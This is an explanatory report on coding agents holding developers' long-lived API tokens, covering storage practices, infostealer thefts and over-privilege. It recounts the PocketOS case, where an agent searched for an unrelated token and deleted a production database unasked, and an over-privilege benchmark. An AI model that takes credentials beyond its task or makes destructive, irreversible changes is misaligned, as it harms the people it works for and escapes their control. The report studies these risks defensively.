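# Long-lived SaaS tokens on developer laptops: the risks of giving coding agents a user's full permissions, and what could replace the practice

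## How a coding agent comes to hold a developer's tokens

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and calls online services to carry out a programming task. Much of what a programmer works with is in software as a service (SaaS), applications that a provider runs and customers reach over the internet, such as GitHub for code and Slack for messages. Other programs can use these services through an application programming interface (API), but they usually have to send an API token, a string proving that they may make the request. Developers commonly create a token by hand and copy it into a file on their own machine, where the agent or one of its helper programs reads it.

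Many of these tokens are long-lived, staying valid for months or until someone revokes them. Whoever holds one can usually do whatever its owner can do. Developers gave such tokens to scripts long before agents existed, but an agent, unlike a script, does not follow the same few steps each time. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a hardware-based replacement, argues that agents make the arrangement worse because they read material written by strangers, start other programs that their own safeguards do not monitor, and act at machine speed with nobody checking each step. A thief may take the token, the agent may make mistakes with it, or an outsider may steer the agent through text it reads, and a remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for the others.

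### What an agent can reach on a laptop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. When asked to fix failing tests, it runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. The model chooses each step, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the command line.

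An operating system normally runs a program under the account of the person who started it, with that person's rights over files and other programs. The operating system therefore lets the agent open any configuration file that the developer can open. The agent's harness adds its own rules. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. These rules govern when the agent pauses but don't change the account's permissions.

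So an agent may hold credentials before anyone decides to give it any. Ganesan lists what agents typically inherit from a developer's environment: the key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a saved cloud login, and a token for publishing software packages. If the developer has signed in to GitHub's command-line tool, the agent can run that tool too.

### Connecting an agent to GitHub, step by step

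Developers also connect agents to services deliberately, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to an agent as tools, such as "list the open issues" or "create a pull request" (a proposed change to the code). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways of running one. A local server runs on the developer's machine as a subprocess of the agent's application and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over the web. The walk-through below uses GitHub's local server with a personal access token, which a user creates by hand and which lets a program act as that user.

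The developer first generates the token in the developer settings on GitHub's website. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. For a "classic" token, the developer selects scopes, which are broad sets of permitted operations. The `repo` scope, for example, covers work on repositories, the project folders in which GitHub keeps code. A classic token can access every repository its owner can, including the employer's. A "fine-grained" token works only for the resources of one user or organisation, and the developer can limit it to chosen repositories and specific permissions, such as reading code but not changing it.

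GitHub's forms for creating fine-grained and classic tokens both ask for an expiry date but let the user choose none. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* describes a default policy under which organisations limit fine-grained tokens to 366 days but don't require classic tokens to expire. GitHub deletes tokens that go unused for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses regularly.

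Next the developer copies the token into the configuration of the agent's application. In the format that Anthropic's Claude Desktop reads, with a dummy token, the entry looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "/path/to/github-mcp-server",
      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "ghp_DUMMY_TOKEN_NOT_REAL"
      }
    }
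  }
}
```

The `env` block sets an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In the server's June 2026 documentation, GitHub (2026) recommends keeping the token out of this file and referring instead to a variable set elsewhere or to a separate `.env` file. It adds that some applications, including Windsurf, accept only a token written directly into the configuration. GitHub also advises restricting the file so that only its owner can read it. This stops other users of the machine from reading the file, but not an agent running as the owner.

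When the application starts, it launches the server and passes it the token. According to a January changelog post (GitHub, 2026), the server looks up the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools they do not cover; with a fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub rejects any request the token does not permit.

Suppose the developer now asks which bugs are open in a project. The model selects the issue-listing tool, and the server turns the call into a web request whose essential lines are these:

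```
GET /repos/example-org/shop/issues
Authorization: Bearer ghp_DUMMY_TOKEN_NOT_REAL
```

GitHub looks up the token, finds the account it belongs to and responds as it would to that user. The word "Bearer" means the token works for anyone who presents it, without further proof of identity. GitHub's *Authenticating to the REST API* describes personal access tokens as acting "as your identity", within the limits chosen at creation. GitHub can't tell from the token whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

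The model does not need to see the token during this exchange, because the server adds it. The developer can also restrict the server by switching off groups of tools or starting it in read-only mode, but those settings don't change what the token permits. An agent with a command line can read the token from the configuration file and send its own requests to GitHub, with everything the token permits. The agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can do with the credentials and tools in its reach, can therefore be much wider than the list of tools on the screen.

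### API keys, personal access tokens and OAuth tokens

A personal access token is one of three kinds of credential that developers give to agents. OAuth is the standard for giving a program access to a user's account without sharing the password. The user signs in on the service's own page and approves the program, and the service then issues the program a token.

| | API key | Personal access token | OAuth access token |
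|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The service, when a user or administrator generates one in its settings | The service, when a user generates one in their own account | The service, to a program that the user has approved |
| Whom it represents | Often an organisation or project, sometimes the account that created it | The user | The user, acting through an identifiable program |
| How long it lasts | Usually until someone deletes it | As long as the user chooses, often with "no expiry" on offer | Often hours, with a longer-lived refresh token to obtain the next one |
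| What limits it allows | Few on many services | From broad scopes down to single repositories, depending on the service | The scopes that the user approves at sign-in |

Vendors do not use these names consistently. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes a credential for running its coding agent, Codex, in scheduled jobs where nobody is present to sign in through a browser. It is effectively a personal access token, because a user creates it by hand, it represents that user, and it can be set to "No expiration". In principle, an API key has no direct relation to a person's identity, but *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, from the identity company Okta, reports that administrators connecting tools to Microsoft's Security Copilot typically create the key in the context of a user or service account, so the key carries that account's access.

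### How common the practice is

Most writers cite figures from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), by the security company Astrix. The company collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers, downloaded each one's README, the page that tells users how to install the software, and had a language model classify the READMEs. About 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables.

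The method has several weaknesses, most of which Skverer discloses. About 30% of the repositories did not hold a real server, so the percentages presumably describe closer to 3,700 servers than 5,200. GitHub's search returns only the first 1,000 results for a query, and Astrix sorted by popularity, which skews the sample towards well-known projects. The classifier labelled 26.4% of servers "unknown" because they mentioned credentials but it could not identify the kind. The 88% is the sum of that share, the 53% and the 8.5%, so if every unknown case were a static secret, the share of servers using static secrets would be close to 80%. The 79% for environment variables is also less informative than it seems, since a configuration file like the one above passes its token through an environment variable too. Astrix sells credential management and released a tool for the problem along with the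 survey.

A README shows what a server's author recommends but not how many people followed the advice. The survey also gives a hobby project the same weight as GitHub's own server.

In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro, another security company, examined the code and documentation of a larger sample of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommend a `.env` file for secrets. They describe the alternative as writing credentials into a plain-text JSON file, but do not count how many servers suggest it. The 48% is not comparable to Astrix's 53%, because Trend Micro counted servers by where secrets are stored and Astrix by type of credential, so a server could fall into both groups or neither. Together, the two studies support the looser conclusion that in 2025 instructions to put a long-lived secret in a local file were common and OAuth was rare.

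Counts from 2026 cover remote servers. Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for live ones and contacted each candidate to confirm that it worked, which is firmer evidence than a README. Of 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a static token or API key, so OAuth had a narrow majority among servers that required a credential. OAuth was much rarer in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security test of internet-facing MCP servers. Of the 414 servers audited, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, and most were either open to anyone or protected by a static token. The gap between the two results suggests that they depend heavily on which servers are sampled.

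Neither study could examine local servers on laptops, where developers are most likely to paste in a token. In November 2026, Ganesan still relied on Astrix's numbers for the state of agent tooling. The closest thing to direct evidence of what developers do comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which found 24,008 different secrets in leaked MCP configuration files. This count shows that many developers write real credentials into these files, but it can't be used to estimate the share who do, because a scan for leaks misses files that stayed private.

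### Why developers do it

Coding agents hold developers' tokens partly because developers who built MCP servers copied the official examples. Skverer recalls that the first MCP specification did not cover where to store credentials, and that almost all the sample servers released with it used the simplest kind available: classic personal access tokens for GitHub, personal access tokens for GitLab, and a username and password for the Postgres database. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had built servers the same way.

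The Model Context Protocol also treats local servers differently from remote ones. Zhou and colleagues report that it had no authorization rules for remote servers in November 2024, adopted a full OAuth framework in March 2025, and tightened the rules in June and November of that year. Under the protocol's authorization rules, a local server that uses stdio should not follow the OAuth procedure and should "retrieve credentials from the environment" instead. The July 2026 revision keeps that rule, according to a glossary by Zuplo, an API management company. A short-lived token would also satisfy the rule, but unlike a personal access token, one that expires within hours needs another program to renew it.

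Pasted tokens are easier to support than OAuth, both for a server's author and for the maker of the agent's application. The server's author can support a pasted token by reading one variable, whereas OAuth requires building a sign-in and, if the server has several users, keeping their tokens separate. The application's maker must register an app with GitHub before users can sign in to GitHub's remote server through OAuth, while a personal access token works in any application that supports remote servers. In *Install Claude*, a copy of GitHub's installation guide, GitHub explains that Claude Desktop could not yet complete the OAuth sign-in and directs users to the local server, with a token in the configuration file. Oliveira and Fiser looked for a way to make Claude Desktop fetch the secret from the operating system's protected store but found none, so they wrote their own script to do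 it.

Sometimes a service offers no better alternative that does the job. Not every service supports OAuth. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens over classic ones, but a fine-grained token cannot span several organisations, access GitHub's package registry, or contribute to a public project the developer isn't a member of. Someone who needs a personal access token for any of these must use the classic type, with its access to everything. The same applies to a freelancer working as an outside collaborator on a client's repositories.

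For GitHub, at least, convenience is now a weaker reason to give an agent a personal access token. When its remote server left preview in September 2025, GitHub (2025) promoted OAuth sign-in as simpler, faster and safer than a personal access token. In June 2026, *docs(oauth): stdio OAuth login guide + OAuth-first install config (4/4)*, by the contributor SamMorrowDrums, contained draft instructions that make browser sign-in the default for the local server too. By late July, GitHub (2026) described the local server as using a web link for user login. Customers who run GitHub on their own machines must still register an app before they can use browser sign-in. Under the draft instructions, if the configuration contains a personal access token, the server uses that token and skips the sign-in. A developer who pasted in a classic token with no expiry date in 2025 can therefore install the new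 version and keep using that token.

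## What a thief gains from a token stored in a file

A thief can copy a token from a laptop and use it elsewhere without the agent making a mistake, reading anything hostile or even running. The agent's approval prompts and tool restrictions don't stop the thief, who sends requests straight to GitHub or Slack. The only limits are those of the token itself and any rules the service enforces on everyone.

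### Why a long-lived token suits a thief

A malicious package or editor extension can open the token's file just as the agent can. The attacker also knows where to look, because each application keeps its configuration in a standard place. In *Threat Research*, Okta's study of agents' credentials, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) point out that two common infostealers (malware that collects credentials and sends them to its operator) already search the general settings folders where Claude Desktop keeps its configuration.

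On some machines other users can open the file as well. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that several MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, stored long-term keys in plain text. Trail of Bits found that every account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's configuration file, and Winterford and colleagues saw the same permissions on the default files of the code editors Cursor and VS Code. These checks date from the first half of 2025, so the applications may have changed since.

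A service accepts a bearer token without further proof of identity, so a thief can use it from any computer, usually without a second login factor such as a code sent to the developer's phone. Services ask for the second factor when a person signs in, but programs use tokens to make requests with nobody present. The second factor can protect the account in which the developer creates the token, but it doesn't protect the token's later use.

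A stolen token also keeps working after the developer removes the malware or even wipes the disk, until it expires or someone revokes it at the service. Owners are therefore advised to "rotate" credentials after an incident, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. Many never do. Of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in public GitHub repositories in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The company says teams fear breaking the systems that depend on a secret. Because those secrets were public, a scanner could find them and warn the owner, but the owner of a token copied from a laptop may get no warning.

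### How the copies spread

To revoke a token, the developer has to know that it has leaked, and it could often have leaked from places other than the configuration file. A developer who types a token into a command leaves it in the shell history, a file of past commands. Even if the MCP server runs in a container, a packaged environment separate from the rest of the machine, anyone who can inspect the container's settings can read the token, as Winterford and colleagues show with a GitHub personal access token. Backup software may also copy the whole settings folder to cloud storage unless someone has excluded it.

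Coding agents can leave more copies of a token on disk. Some developers paste a token into the conversation and rely on the model to pass it to the right server, and the application may then save the conversation to disk. Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that any user of the machine could read. One community-built server for the design tool Figma accepted the token in the chat and then wrote a second copy to a file that any user of the machine could read. On some configurations, other users could also change that file. An attacker could then replace the token with one for their own account, and the developer would unknowingly save private designs to the attacker's account.

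A transcript can help a thief even when the token in it has expired. Gen Digital, a consumer security company, notes that developers' conversations with assistants can contain repository names, internal server names and known technical problems, as well as pasted keys. An attacker might otherwise spend days collecting this information.

GitGuardian found an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop in the early-access programme for a product that scans laptops for them. About 40% of the secrets it rated high or critical were in the directories of AI tools and in log files. In a press text carried by Express Computer (2026), the company's chief executive applies the 40% to all secrets, but the narrower wording in the company's own announcement is safer. Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, and credentials for cloud platforms, identity providers and secret managers another 22%,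 so most of the 150 are not tokens that someone pasted in for an agent.

These figures describe a vendor's sample and can't be generalised. The laptops belonged to organisations that had joined a trial of a product for finding secrets, and the announcement doesn't say how many there were. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?*, which reports the same analysis, warns against treating it as an estimate for every developer machine. The average also overstates the number of secrets on a typical laptop, because some machines held thousands.

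Another GitGuardian dataset points to a lower number. Of the machines infected in a November 2025 malware campaign, 44% held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. But 59% of those machines were build runners, the shared computers that compile and test code automatically, and they may hold fewer secrets than a laptop that someone has used for years. Neither dataset gives a reliable figure for an ordinary developer's laptop, though both show that a single infected machine often yields several credentials.

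### What thieves have taken and what followed

That second dataset came from the second wave of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Expel's *Stories from the SOC*, the malware searched each infected machine for keys and tokens and published them in a public GitHub repository. It also used the victim's permissions to release infected versions of more packages. The campaign spread across more than 25,000 repositories.

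According to a timeline published by one victim, the software company Trigger.dev, an engineer installed an infected package on the evening of 24 November, and the attacker was active in the company's GitHub organisation about two hours later. The attacker explored it overnight and was watching through the engineer's access when the engineer started work the next morning. ReversingLabs reports that the attacker then took about ten minutes to overwrite code on 199 branches (parallel versions of a project) in 16 repositories and close 42 pull requests. GitHub's branch protection rules blocked attempts to push code to the production branches of the most important repositories. Trigger.dev had set those rules on GitHub itself, so they still applied when the attacker had an engineer's credentials.

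In a later wave, one stolen token led to a theft at GitHub. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) dates the wave's start to 11 May 2026, when attackers released malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages. A contributor to Nx, a tool for managing large codebases, installed one of them that evening. The contributor's project was set to reject packages less than a week old, but its installation tool was too old to support the setting and ignored it without warning. Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the malware took the login token that GitHub's command-line tool keeps on the machine and used it within 74 seconds.

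The token was still in use more than four days later, on 15 and 16 May, but from different client software. Hsu suggests that the thief may have resold it, changed tools or handed over to a second person. On 18 May someone published a malicious version of the company's editor extension, Nx Console, under the contributor's name. It was on Microsoft's marketplace for 18 minutes, long enough to reach many machines because many editors update extensions automatically. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx counted about 6,000 activations in its own data and had not reconciled the two numbers when it published its account.

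The malicious Nx Console extension collected GitHub tokens, server login keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) adds Claude Code configurations to the list. It also reports that the group responsible, TeamPCP, repeatedly breaks into a trusted tool, steals credentials from the developers who install it, and uses them to break into the next tool. One of the infected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls the attacker's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories "directionally consistent" with the company's own findings. GitHub replaced its critical secrets and, as a precaution, the key it uses to sign one of its products.

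Nx saw the stolen token in its own logs, but GitHub's update doesn't say which credential the attacker used to copy its repositories. The Nx token came from an OAuth sign-in in the browser and was not a personal access token pasted into a file. The malware could still take it because any program running as the contributor could get hold of it. The token was also reusable and kept working for days.

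Thieves have also begun to target coding agents' files. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports findings about the Aoki infostealer that the security company Symantec published on 15 October. Early versions stole from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also takes Claude's settings file, the configuration and `.env` files of OpenAI's Codex, tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini, and Amazon cloud credentials. Symantec says a thief can sell an AI key or run up usage on the victim's account, and may reach the repositories and cloud services connected to that account.

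So far this evidence shows what criminals want more than what they have done. 一色 (2026) observes in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている OpenCodeのキー流出とインフォスティーラー「Aoki」から学ぶ対策* that Symantec gives no number of victims and doesn't show how anyone used the stolen AI credentials. Another security company, Check Point, has examined what appears to be the same program under the name Aokigahara. Its researchers could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused the credentials, according to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*. They also found that separate modules target AI accounts and developers' other secrets, with no proof that attackers combine them.

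### Is a compromised laptop lost anyway?

In most of these cases malware was already running on the developer's machine, and one might object that by then it hardly matters where the token was. 一色 concedes as much: a careful choice of storage can't fully protect someone whose computer an attacker has taken over. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. To steal a token from a laptop, an attacker must get a program running there under the developer's account.
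2. That program can do whatever the developer can do, including using every service the developer is signed in to.
3. A better way of handling tokens would leave the attacker with all of that access.
4. Better handling therefore gains nothing, and the effort should go into keeping malware out.

Thieves often steal tokens by running malware on the laptop, but not always. A token can also leak through a backup, a shared computer, or a flaw in an unrelated program that lets an outsider read files. It can also leak when the developer uploads the configuration file along with a project, which is how GitGuardian found many secrets in MCP configuration files.

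How much an attacker can do with access to a developer's laptop depends on how long they stay. Some malware just reads what it can find and sends it off. A plain-text token is easy to steal this way because the file contains everything the thief needs. A token in a password manager is harder to steal, since the malware has to be running while the manager is unlocked. An intruder who stays on the machine can wait for the developer to unlock it, run the developer's own tools, and collect each new token as the old one expires.

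The malicious Claude Code extension of 29 October 2026 was an attempt at the second kind of attack. Someone had altered Anthropic's extension, and Cursor's marketplace offered the altered version for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users by Cursor's estimate. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the machine. The extension also sent back the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords, but not their values. Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, thinks the attacker could have used the names to decide which machines to go after first.

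The remote access failed on most Macs and Windows machines because one step needed administrator rights that the extension lacked. Cursor also had the attacker's server taken offline, but still advised users to rotate every credential the machine could reach from a different, trusted computer, because an attacker who did get in could have read them later. If the extension had sent the values as well as the names, shutting down the server would not have protected any token already copied.

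Nx Console's malicious version collected credentials at once and also installed a backdoor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* (2026) describes an infostealer that lets its operator run further commands on the victim's machine, which criminals typically do for hands-on intrusions against selected victims. They have to choose which victims to spend time on, whereas a program can copy files from thousands of laptops with no extra effort. For a developer whom nobody selects, the first sweep of files may be the whole attack, and the harm then depends largely on whether that sweep finds a working token.

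This leaves premise 3, and the best argument for it comes from the browser. When a developer signs in to a website, the browser stores a session cookie, a string that keeps them signed in. The cookie is also a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can skip the second login factor. TechRadar's *'Stolen session cookies render MFA irrelevant'* describes malware that rents for $900 a month and restores stolen sessions for its customers. A stolen session can be worth more than a stolen token because it opens everything its owner can see on the site, while a fine-grained GitHub token may open only one repository. Even if the developer deleted every pasted token, a thief could still steal the sessions.

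A token in a plain file is more exposed than a browser cookie, because browsers encrypt their cookies and malware can read a text file without decrypting anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026) reports that one infostealer aimed at developers did get past the encryption, but its makers had to build a special component and keep it up to date with new versions of Chrome.

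Sessions also tend to expire, although how soon depends on the service. Winterford and colleagues contrast the brief window that a stolen session gives a thief with the persistent access that comes with a static token. A later count by the same company suggests that the window is often not so brief. Okta (2026) examined sessions in a collection of infostealer data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026, taken from 5,871 machines, and checked how many had not yet expired on that day:

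| Provider | Stolen sessions | Not yet expired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

Some of the unexpired sessions may no longer have worked, because a user can sign out and a service can cancel a session early. Even so, the numbers for Google and Microsoft suggest that a stolen session can be a serious loss. The case for removing stored tokens should therefore rest on what they add to that loss. Nearly every developer has browser sessions, with or without an agent. A token with no expiry date gives the thief one more credential, and signing out of the browser does not revoke it.

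The objection therefore applies only while an intruder remains, not after they have gone or to thieves who only copy files. The Nx theft shows how much of the damage can come after the intruder has gone. A token that expired after an hour would not have prevented the misuse in the first 74 seconds, but the thief could not have used it again on 15 May.

### What an operating system's keychain changes

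The simplest alternative to a plain file is the operating system's protected store, such as the macOS keychain or its Windows equivalent, which encrypts secrets. Trail of Bits considers these stores far preferable to a plain-text file, even one that only its owner can read. Some MCP servers already use them. The server for Auth0, a sign-in service, asks the user to approve access through OAuth, saves the credentials in the macOS keychain by default and removes them when the user signs out.

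A keychain protects well against stray copies of a token. A program that searches the disk for text resembling a token won't find it in the configuration file, and neither will another user of the machine. A backup contains only the encrypted version, and a developer who accidentally uploads the configuration file doesn't upload the token with it.

Storing the token in a keychain gives much less protection against malware designed to target keychains. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a program linked to North Korea that was built to copy the whole login keychain. The copy is encrypted, so the thief also needs a way to unlock it, but the same program gave its operator a live command line on the victim's machine.

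Malware can also avoid the encryption by getting the secret from a trusted tool. Hsu lists three ways a program running as the developer could have obtained the token from GitHub's command-line tool: reading the file that holds it, running the tool's command for printing it, or searching the tool's memory while it runs. Nx could not determine which the malware used. Moving the token into a keychain prevents the first but may not prevent the other two, because the tool still has to fetch the token to work.

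Nx responded by stopping its developers from using the tool directly and having a password manager, 1Password, supply the token only when a command needs it. The company had recommended this before the theft but could not check whether people did it, and the contributor's machine was not set up that way. This setup shortens how long the token is available, but theft is still possible. If a developer had a 1Password command-line session open when the malicious Nx Console extension ran, the extension took the contents of that session too.

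An agent's local MCP server has the same weakness as GitHub's tool. A script can fetch the token from the keychain when the server starts, but the server then holds it in memory. An agent that prints its environment variables while debugging may write the token into a log. A leaked copy is still a long-lived bearer token, and its value to a thief depends on how soon it expires and whether it works on another machine.

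## What the agent can do by mistake with the user's full permissions

An agent can also do damage by using a token for something nobody asked for, even if no one has stolen the token and the agent has read no hostile text. This can happen whenever the agent has broader permissions than its task requires, as it nearly always does when it holds a developer's general-purpose token.

### What the task needs and what the token allows

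*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats effective authority as a set of operation-resource pairs, such as "delete" and "the customer database". The excess is every pair in this set that the task does not need.

One example is an agent that uses GitHub's MCP server with a classic token carrying the `repo` scope. A developer asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. The token gives the agent about 40 tools that work in every repository the developer can access, and 16 of them can make changes.

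What an agent is authorized to do can differ from what it is technically able to do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) calls what it is authorized to do the agent's mandate, and infers it from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. This evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave the question open. A developer who asks an agent to repair the login on a test server has presumably allowed it to edit a settings file but not to delete customer records. Whether it may restart the database is unclear, and a careful colleague would ask. The token contains none of this information, so the service can check whether the token permits a request but not whether the task called for it.

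### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by its founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which stores a service's data, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. Deleting the volume required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains for the company's services with Railway's command-line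 tool.

The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. The API required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared too. Crane points out that Railway kept them in the same volume and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

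The deleted data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane reports that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab also writes that the API call had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

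Railway changed its API within days. Customers could already undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48 hours to the API and cites this incident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it explains each token's scope to the person creating it.

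Sources give different dates for the deletion. Crane's post places it on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which would be 24 April. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

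The uncertainty about the agent's reasons matters more. Railway confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it. Most other details come from Crane, who wrote his post after contacting lawyers and while his customers were still without their data. Early press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retell his post without independently confirming it.

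Crane's evidence for why the agent deleted the volume is the agent's own explanation, which he calls a confession. When he asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but a language model produces such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The full session log would be better evidence, but neither Crane nor Railway published it alongside their accounts. The agent also admitted to breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted covers commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The other rule it quoted, against guessing, fits better.

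### The agent's, the customer's and the host's part

The agent turned a small problem into a large one when it could have reported the mismatch and waited. It searched for a credential that nobody had given it for this job and used it on a volume without finding out which environment the volume belonged to.

PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, and the token covered everything in the account. Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes. He also claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the easiest way through Railway's form produced a token with more access than the work required. Both may be partly right, because these limits control where a token works but not which operations it allows. If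 the custom domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that environment could presumably still have deleted its database. PocketOS also seems to have had no recent backup outside Railway.

Railway let one request permanently delete a database, which was a risk for people as well as agents. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API call as in the PocketOS case, and does not mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

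Of the three, Railway could have prevented the most harm with the least effort. With the 48-hour delay in place, Crane could have restored the volume that afternoon, regardless of what the agent had done or which token it had found. But a delay protects only against deletion. An agent with the same token could still change a live setting or irreversibly expose a password by printing it in a log that others can read.

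### The gap that remains after an incident

Salomon and colleagues at the company Bluebear Security argue that security teams should treat an agent's excess authority itself as the vulnerability. When a product has a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue, its maker issues a patch and the customer installs it. An agent with too much authority may have no such flaw to patch, because every component can be working exactly as documented.

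In one reported case, three developers on a team had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just created these temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised, no data was lost, and the team did not treat them as incidents. But the setup had no way to check whether a table was temporary or critical before the command ran.

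Blocking this one command would leave the setup unchanged, and the next task might produce a different harmful action. Salomon and colleagues therefore sort the setups into six recurring patterns. The last column applies them to PocketOS.

| Pattern | What it means | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent may act without approval on systems where a mistake is costly | Unclear, since Crane does not describe the approval settings |
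| Unreviewed installed capability | Plugins, extensions or MCP servers give the agent powers that nobody approved | No sign of it |
| Over-broad connector authority | A connector to a service offers more operations than the task needs | No, the agent called the API directly |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires | Yes, the token for custom domains |
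| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can act where the records are too poor to show what it did | Unclear |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | Ordinary development sessions can reach production | Yes, from staging to the live database |

The patterns are a useful checklist, but they don't show how common any of these setups is. Salomon and colleagues drew them from their own field observations and existing guidance, and the records behind the case of the three developers are confidential.

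### How often agents use more power than they need

PocketOS is one case, and Crane's post became news because it was dramatic. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested the underlying behaviour under controlled conditions. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, coding and cloud infrastructure. In each one, the agent receives a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools are standard and three carry higher privileges.

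In one scenario, the agent's task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The standard tools do this through the usual personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent picks a tool before trying every sufficient tool with a lower privilege level.

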